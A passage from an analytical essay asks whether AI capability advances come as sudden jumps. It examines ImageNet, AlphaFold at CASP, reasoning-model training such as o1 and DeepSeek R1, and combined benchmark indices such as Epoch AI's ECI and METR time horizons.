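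Measured in percentage points, the ImageNet error rate dropped sharply in 2012 and by smaller amounts afterward. The later gains had to shrink because an error rate can't fall below zero, and from 2015 on less than 4% error remained. Relative reductions in error are a better guide to how fast the methods were improving, though they cover only one year before AlexNet.

The trend was faster partly because AlexNet changed what other researchers worked on. According to Entropic Thoughts, only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012, but almost all did the following year. Many groups were then refining the same kind of network, which also became 44 times as efficient to train by 2019. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 5.1% for the better of the human annotators on the ImageNet task. The winning programs passed this level in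 2015, three years after AlexNet.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested their methods every two years.

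*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how the protein-structure contest works. Experimental laboratories tell the organizers about structures that they have just determined but not made public, or that they expect to determine soon. Entrants receive only the proteins' sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions, though automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In 2020, 97 research groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions.

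The main measure is the global distance test (GDT) score, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) explains. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and compares the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It then calculates

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 angstrom of their true position (a ten-billionth of a meter), P₂ is the percentage within 2 angstroms, and so on. If 50% of the atoms are within 1 angstrom, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 77.5.

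Random predictions score around 20. A score of about 50 means the overall fold is roughly right, and a score above 90 means most of the details are also right. Experimental structures contain errors, so even a perfect method would rarely score 100.

### Co-evolution and the end of a long plateau

The hardest CASP targets are proteins that don't resemble any known structure. Predictions for them barely improved for about ten years before 2012, then began improving again because of a method that uses evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Researchers can compare the sequences of many related proteins, find pairs of amino acids that change together, and infer that they touch.

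Researchers first proposed this in 1994, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues report no significant progress between 2000 and 2014, even though sequence data grew enormously. The next table shows how accurately the best groups predicted contacts between distant parts of the chain. It also gives the best median GDT score on the hardest targets, taken from *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021).

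| Contest | Correct contacts | Best median GDT, hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP11, 2014 | About 20% | Not given |
| CASP12, 2016 | Just under 50% | About 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 | About 70% | 58.9 (AlphaFold) |
| CASP14, 2020 | No further improvement | 87 (AlphaFold 2) |

Contact accuracy made its largest gain in 2016, before DeepMind entered, and didn't improve in 2020, when the GDT score rose by 28 points. By 2020, most groups had switched from predicting contacts to predicting distances.

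Experts also disagree about how much the 2016 gain mattered. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute it to better statistical methods and think contact predictions were still too inaccurate to help much with whole structures. AlQuraishi considers the improvement in structures between 2014 and 2016 about as large as the one AlphaFold brought two years later. He notes that the earlier improvement received few if any headlines because academic groups achieved it.

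### AlphaFold in 2018

The first AlphaFold predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, not just whether they were in contact. Its neural network gave each possible distance a probability. DeepMind then turned these probabilities into an energy function, roughly

E = −Σ ln[p(d)/p₀(d)]

where d is the distance between a pair of amino acids in a candidate structure, p(d) is the probability the network gave to that distance, p₀(d) is a baseline probability that doesn't depend on the particular sequence, and the sum runs over all pairs. A structure has low energy if its distances are ones that the network considered likely. After adding a conventional physics term, the program adjusted the structure step by step to lower the energy.

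AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's improvement was about 1.8 times the average gain per CASP contest between 2012 and 2016. Since contests are two years apart, that is about 3.6 years of progress in two, or about 1.6 years ahead of trend. The next-best group, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly the average amount. AlQuraishi recommended taking these figures with "a mountainful of salt", because the trend covered only three contests and the difficulty of the targets varies.

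AlQuraishi also explained why the gain was about twice the usual size. A few weeks before the results, Jinbo Xu had released a paper on predicting distances, but Xu used a simple method to turn them into a structure. Zhang's group had a sophisticated method for folding the protein but predicted only contacts. AlphaFold combined the two strengths, which no academic group had done. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple new ideas and half to the engineering of its network.

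### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

Two years later, AlphaFold 2's median GDT score was 92.4 over all targets. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 angstroms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide. AlphaFold 2 did best on 88 of 97 targets, according to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020). The first AlphaFold had done best on only a third of targets.

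AlphaFold 2's predictions were so unusual that other researchers' methods for estimating accuracy mostly failed to rank them as the best. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CASP groups predicted the structures of ten proteins from the virus and used dozens of methods to estimate which predictions were most accurate. Laboratories later determined two of the structures, and the AlphaFold team's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one method had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that methods based on agreement between groups failed because the best predictions were very different from everyone else's.

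AlQuraishi wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance as rapid as AlphaFold 2. He compared it to a model winning ImageNet in 2012 with the accuracy of 2020. He rejected the popular comparison with AlexNet's victory, which he considered incremental beside AlphaFold 2.

In 2018 he expected that scores above 90 on most targets would take about another ten years. AlphaFold 2 reached them at the next contest, two years later, so it was about eight years ahead of his forecast. Its lead is shorter when measured against past scores.

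| Basis of comparison | AlphaFold 2's lead |
|---|---|
| GDT points gained per year, 2016–2018 | About 1 year |
| Share of the remaining shortfall from 100 removed per year, 2016–2018 | About 4 years |
| Pace before AlphaFold, counting both versions as one advance | About 5 years |
| AlQuraishi's forecast of 2018 | About 8 years |

The first three figures are for the hardest targets. The best median score rose by about 19 points from 2016 to 2018 and by 28 points in the next two years, so AlphaFold 2 was only a year ahead of the pace set by the first AlphaFold. The third row uses AlQuraishi's factor of 1.8 to estimate the earlier pace at about 10.5 points per contest. At that pace, the rise from 40 to 87 would have taken nine years instead of four. As with AlexNet, the trends are too short to choose confidently between these figures. Including the flat decade before 2012 in the trend would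 make the lead longer, possibly much longer than ten years.

AlQuraishi had noticed the faster pace and wrote in 2018 that if it continued, the average score on hard targets would reach about 85 by 2022. He saw no reason to expect that without new conceptual breakthroughs, but the trend predicted later results better than his judgment of what was feasible.

The comparison with ImageNet also depends on how often each contest takes place. AlphaFold 2 reduced the median shortfall on hard targets from 41 points to 13 in two years, a factor of 3.2. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by a factor of 3.3 between 2013 and 2015, but that drop is not usually called a jump, partly because the 2014 contest divided it into two steps. An annual CASP might also have recorded a smoother rise. The two contests' scores measure different things, so the similar factors don't show that the advances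 were equally important.

### One insight or many parts

AlphaFold 2 had a new design rather than a larger version of AlphaFold's. Earlier systems summarized the sequences of related proteins as statistics before giving them to a network. AlphaFold 2 processes the sequences directly, using attention as the transformer does. The main part of its network is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that pass information back and forth between a table representing the related sequences and a table representing each pair of amino acids.

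Part of the Evoformer enforces consistency among distances. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be very far from C, so the network updates its information about each pair using the other two sides of the triangle. A second module then places every amino acid in three-dimensional space. Because a single network turns sequences into a finished structure, DeepMind could train all its parts together to make that structure accurate.

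Jumper and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaFold 2 mattered by removing them one at a time and comparing the results with the average of three complete versions, using 87 pieces of protein from CASP14 and 2,261 other protein chains. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the work, concludes that many different mechanisms contributed and that their effects largely add up to the total.

Several parts of AlphaFold can partly substitute for one another. The network has two ways of updating triangles, and either one alone is enough to produce accurate structures, but using both is better. Feeding the output back through the network several times also improved accuracy markedly. So did a second round of training on AlphaFold's own confident predictions for proteins of unknown structure, chosen from about 350,000 sequences, though the network was still highly accurate without it.

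These ablations suggest that no single trick explains AlphaFold 2. But every altered version still used attention, so the ablations don't measure how much DeepMind gained by replacing the convolutional network of 2018 with attention. Kryshtafovych and colleagues list that replacement among the four significant changes that DeepMind described at the conference. The other three were predicting the structure directly, building in facts about protein geometry, and estimating the accuracy of each part of a prediction.

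Many of the ideas DeepMind used had precedents. AlQuraishi had published a network that predicted structure directly from sequence information, and another group had developed one at about the same time. Neither network was competitive, perhaps because both made little use of related sequences. Other researchers had designed networks whose results don't depend on how a molecule is rotated, and AlQuraishi's group had been working on a similar idea for two years when DeepMind overtook it.

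### How quickly others followed

In 2020, the other leading groups did better than the first AlphaFold had done in 2018, and even the public servers roughly matched it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that DeepMind hadn't released its code. AlphaFold 2's lead shrank even faster. In July 2021, less than eight months after the contest results, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which was built on similar ideas. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe its reported accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's. The group had developed it before DeepMind published a full description of AlphaFold 2's method.

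Other researchers could therefore reproduce most of the advance once they knew it was possible and roughly how it worked, but they might not have made it by 2021 on their own.

DeepMind didn't enter CASP15 in 2022, but the most successful entrants used AlphaFold. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," Yang Zhang said in Nature's *After AlphaFold*. Predictions of protein complexes had improved little in 2020, but they improved sharply in 2022 as groups adapted the new methods to complexes. By CASP16 in 2024, predicting the overall fold of a single protein domain was nearly a solved problem, and leading groups were still building on AlphaFold.

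ImageNet errors kept falling quickly for several years after AlexNet, but scores for single proteins had little room to rise after AlphaFold 2. CASP results therefore can't show whether there was a lasting change in the rate of progress on that problem.

### The case for a jump and the case against

AlphaFold 2 is some of the strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view that AI can advance abruptly. Only a handful of researchers worked on Go before AlphaGo, whereas AlQuraishi counts dozens of academic groups working on protein structure, probably with researchers in the low hundreds, and they had worked on the problem for decades. Specialists had also doubted that this kind of advance was possible. In 2008, CASP introduced a separate category for refining predictions with physical simulations, on the assumption that methods based on data could never reach atomic accuracy by themselves. AlphaFold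 2 refuted that assumption. Bouatta and colleagues call its result "a qualitative leap without historical parallel in CASP".

On the other reading, a well-funded team combined known parts better than anyone else. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's specialized AI chips for several weeks, which was a lot by academic standards. Its team listed 18 joint first authors on one contest abstract, whereas academic researchers need individual credit to advance. Christiano's point about neglected problems may also apply, because AlQuraishi called protein-structure prediction badly neglected and complained that drug companies had spent almost nothing on it.

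Money alone is a weak explanation for DeepMind's success, though. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but these were divided among competing groups. They also say that the first of DeepMind's two systems relied directly on ideas from the CASP community, while the second owed much to DeepMind's own insights.

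AlphaFold 2's performance is arguably the clearest jump in the AI record, because it came in a blind test with many experienced competitors. But the jump was in results, and the ablations show that it came from several ideas working together. AlQuraishi suggests that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, different laboratories would probably have published many of the same ideas one by one. CASP scores might then have risen in several smaller steps.

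## What reasoning training added

Reasoning models have no equivalent of CASP's blind test, and their developers publish test scores but keep most training details secret. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1 scored among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a qualifying exam for the national Mathematical Olympiad. It solved about 74% of AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading conventional model. The improvement wasn't universal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports only modest scores for o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

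### The published steps before o1

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more problems if the prompt contains examples with the reasoning written out. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, raised the score of Google's PaLM model on grade-school word problems from 18% to 57%. It needed no extra training, but it helped only large models. Later that year, another group found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt often worked.

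Researchers also began training models on reasoning that the models themselves wrote. In a 2022 method called STaR, a model writes out solutions to many problems. The researchers train it on the solutions that reach the right answer, then repeat the process. When the model fails, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. On a test of everyday knowledge, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size.

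The third step was to reward correct reasoning as well as correct answers. In 2023, OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to math problems, then trained a model to score steps. Using these scores to choose among many attempted solutions gave the right answer to 78% of problems, compared with 72% when the scores came from a model trained only on whether final answers were correct.

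OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of this earlier work went into o1. It says only that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) taught the model to use its chain of thought productively.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of a model at o1's level when it released R1 in January 2025. Its researchers began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to predict text, giving it no human-written solutions to imitate.

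For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, along with a reward for using the required format. The training algorithm then compares the answers within the group:

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

where r_i is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

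As training continued, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. It next had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones and retrained the base model on these and other examples, much as in STaR. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness as well as reasoning. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps but found it impractical, so at least one of the ideas that preceded o1 wasn't necessary.

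Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The results also depend on the starting model. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied similar training to models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The larger model reached 89% on AIME after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200. The smaller model needed a hand-designed reward before it would check its answers, but the larger one began doing so without it. This suggests that the same training would have achieved less with the models of 2022, though two sizes are too few to show how the gain grows with scale.

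### An estimate of the compute-equivalent gain

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

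The gain from reasoning training varied a lot by subject. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest reasoning setting, it was four times as large on competition math problems as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, reasoning models did no better than conventional ones. There was little or no gain on two tests, guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. On most others, reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher, but benchmarks tend to have answers that a program can check, and reasoning training works best on problems of that kind.

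Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had to guess which conventional model each reasoning model came from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3, the successor to o1, on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. They had too few data points to fit curves for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok models. Their curve also attributes all of the earlier GPT models' improvement to compute, although methods were improving too. This overstates the effect of compute, so the estimated gain from reasoning may be too low.

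A tenfold gain isn't unusual for a change made after pre-training. In 2023, Tom Davidson and three colleagues surveyed such changes, including better prompts, access to tools and ways of choosing among several answers. They found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase, on the tests where researchers had tried them. Fine-tuning for these methods typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Reasoning training stands out more for the range of tasks it improves than for the size of the gain. Ho and Berg think it may have been a larger advance than the transformer on the tests they used. Their view is consistent with the 7-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, but not with the MIT team's estimate of 352-fold.

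### How much comes from longer answers

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its extended reasoning switched off, so Ho and Berg compared both settings with its presumed predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed roughly half of the compute-equivalent gain to training and half to longer reasoning, so a tenfold gain would split into two factors of about 3.2. But even with extended reasoning off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one, so some of the half attributed to training came from longer answers.

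The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model scored at its own answer length. He counted that gap as the effect of training and the rest of the improvement as the effect of longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
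|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The exact shares depend on one pair of models and on a straight line that can't continue to 100%. There is also no unique way to divide the credit, because training taught the model to use reasoning up to about 30 times as long, and the older model might have gained little from writing that much. AlphaGo posed the same problem, because part of its advance was that it could use more hardware.

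Whether reasoning training made AI more efficient depends on how often people use the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that training an early reasoning model takes only about 1.01 times as much compute as training its base model, but answering a question can take 30 times as much. The model is trained only once, while the extra compute for longer answers adds up with each use.

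Suppose that training a conventional model takes 1 unit of compute and answering all its users' questions takes another. A reasoning model whose answers are 30 times as long needs about 31 units in total. A conventional model trained with ten times the compute might perform equally well. If its size and training text grew in the proportions Chinchilla recommends, it would be about three times as large and use about three times the compute per answer, for a total of about 10 + 3 = 13 units. If people ask only a tenth as many questions, the reasoning model needs about 4 units and the larger conventional one about 10.3. The totals are equal when the original model uses about a third as much compute for answers as for training. Ord says leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a tenfold gain in training efficiency may not reduce total compute for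 questions that need long reasoning.

The extra cost may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase would disappear in about one and a half to two years. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Cheaper hardware and smaller models contribute to this trend, so it doesn't show that reasoning training became more efficient.

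### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

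Training can make a model more accurate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its chance to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average on single attempts rises from 5% to 30%, but it can now solve at most one of the two, however often it tries.

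Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's solutions beat their base models at every number of attempts.

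The training formula suggests why. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. When they trained the models before reinforcement learning on a few of a teacher's solutions to problems at the edge of the models' ability, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. The teacher supplied information that the models lacked, so this doesn't show that trial and error alone would have been enough.

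Other experiments have found that training did expand what models could solve. In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that pass@1024 usually fell in math but rose from 34% to 51% on a planning task that the base model rarely solved. It also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used those strategies. For models that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result.

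The answer therefore seems to depend on the task and on what the base model can already do. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing ability more reliable, much of o1's ability had built up gradually during pre-training, and its scores jumped when OpenAI found a way to use that ability. The greater reliability would still be an improvement for users, who often can't tell which of 256 answers is correct.

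### Returns to more reasoning training

Khatri and colleagues ran more than 400,000 processor-hours of experiments to measure how performance improves with more reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that the results fit

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R(C) is the share of problems solved after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half closely. Their best recipe combined existing methods, and one of its largest gains came from more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This looks much more like the refinement in the NanoGPT speedrun than a series of new insights.

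Ord expects further gains from reinforcement learning to take much more compute. OpenAI's graphs for o1 show that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. He estimates that matching the second gain through training would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The early increases added little to total training compute only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. o3 used ten times as much as o1, but this may have raised total training compute by only about 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this equal split by July 2025.

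Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because the original graphs contain few points and OpenAI removed their compute figures. It also notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as the algorithm DeepSeek used, so better methods could change the returns.

Evidence from 2026 shows continued gains, but with diminishing returns. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports smooth improvement with more reinforcement learning, on single attempts and on 16 attempts, and on problems outside the training set. These are the company's own results, and 16 attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim. The growth was logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the amount of training by a constant factor. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that pre-training loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning,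 so diminishing returns in pre-training carry over to reasoning.

### A jump or a faster stretch

At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 2.3 years of progress. The full version of o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, so a gain of that size put it about 1.7 years ahead of trend. Even a 100-fold gain, the top of Ho and Berg's range, would put it only about four years ahead. These figures are rough, because the yearly rate was measured on text prediction and the gain on science and math tests. They also leave out the extra computation needed for longer answers, which would reduce the lead.

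The step was larger in competition math, but it was spread over three releases. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the full o1 in December and o3 the following April, with large improvements each time. DeepSeek matched o1 within months, so other developers could reproduce the method once they knew it worked.

The evidence fits the start of a faster stretch better than a single jump, and capability indices have risen faster since 2024. Part of the speed came from increased spending. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in early 2025. He expected that growth to slow to about fourfold a year once it caught up with total training compute, possibly in 2026. This pattern fits Christiano's view of neglected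 problems, since developers had spent very little on reasoning training before o1. That view also implies that the faster stretch could end even if researchers keep finding new ideas at the same rate.

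## Combined capability scores and sudden jumps on single benchmarks

To show that AI capabilities have risen faster since 2024, researchers have to compare models over several years, but most benchmarks aren't useful for that long. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later ones near 100%, so the scores can't show which of the early models is better, or which of the later ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of capability, using models tested on several benchmarks to link them.

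### Many tests on one scale

The method gives each model m a capability, C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D_b, and assumes that

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is steep if the tasks in the benchmark are all about equally hard. With a slope of 4, a model half a unit below the difficulty scores 12% and one half a unit above it scores 88%.

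The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They didn't use release dates or compute, so the fit doesn't assume steady progress. Even so, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

A single combined score doesn't show differences between kinds of ability. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A sudden gain in one skill can therefore barely raise the average.

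Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated histories in which the pace of progress doubled at some date, fitted two straight segments to the best models' scores, and counted an acceleration if the second segment was at least twice as steep as the first. With moderate noise, they could detect the change within two or three months, but they also counted an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, which is just below their threshold. The test detects only changes of rate, so it would miss a jump followed by a return to the old pace.

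### A faster trend and a modest step

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterward. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

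This analysis can't show a jump either, because it forces the two lines to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removes that restriction. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of math tests), the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a jump is weaker than the evidence for faster progress.

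The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three consist largely of programming and math problems, which suit reasoning training, so the acceleration may be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

When Epoch AI updated the two ECI trend lines in September 2026, reasoning models had gained 14 points a year and other models 6. In September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Scores vary so much around the lines that o1-mini, at 136.6, was still within the range expected for the next non-reasoning model (about 127 to 138). The full o1, three months later, was clearly above that range.

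A step in September 2024 could also explain why the estimated acceleration seems to start too early. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backward, so an analysis that requires the lines to meet will tend to put the change months before the first reasoning model, as Epoch AI's did. Alternatively, conventional models may have already begun to improve faster.

AI Impacts' method can also measure the size of each step, using the average rate since GPT-4 as the trend. The table gives the five largest rises in Epoch AI's list of record holders, which runs from March 2023 to June 2026.

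| Model | Release | Rise over previous record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 points | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 points | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 points | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 points | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 points | 0.1 |

The figure for o1-mini is high because the record had barely risen in the year after GPT-4. But o1-mini was only about 0.6 years ahead of the longer trend of 8.3 points a year.

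A larger step may have come in November 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI, almost exactly on the trend line. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The trend prediction for mid-November was 168, with a 90% interval of about 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range. The trend line rises 14 points a year, which puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead of it.

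The rise of eight points may be partly an artifact. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. GPT-4 is at 122 on Globaia's chart but was at 126 in Epoch AI's September data. Other models may also have held the record between Astra and Fable 5.2. Globaia asks whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, but we can't tell from one result.

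A record on the index also doesn't mean that a model has crossed a practical threshold. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two highest-scoring, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers Fable 5.2 no better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for long or difficult tasks.

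### METR's task lengths

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, puts growth at about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year since. Estimates of when the rate changed range from early 2024 to October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that o1-preview came too late to have caused a change in February or March 2024, and that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend.

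The trend also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its task collection for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making progress look faster. Its estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The largest recent step in the series is probably Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) as 12 hours, compared with 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. At one doubling every 131 days, that puts Opus 4.6 about two and a half months ahead of trend. But the confidence interval for its 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so it may not have improved on GPT-5.2 at all. The 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes, so someone who needs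 reliable results would have seen almost no change.

A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% time horizons looked more like a jump than a lasting acceleration. In the commenter's view, they stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to their old slope after o3, but at a higher level. The commenter was judging a graph by eye, and there are too few later measurements to check this.

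METR's tasks have become too short to measure the best models reliably. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's data file had no logged updates between then and early October, so the time-horizon data can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or any later model was a jump.

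### Sharp rises on single tests

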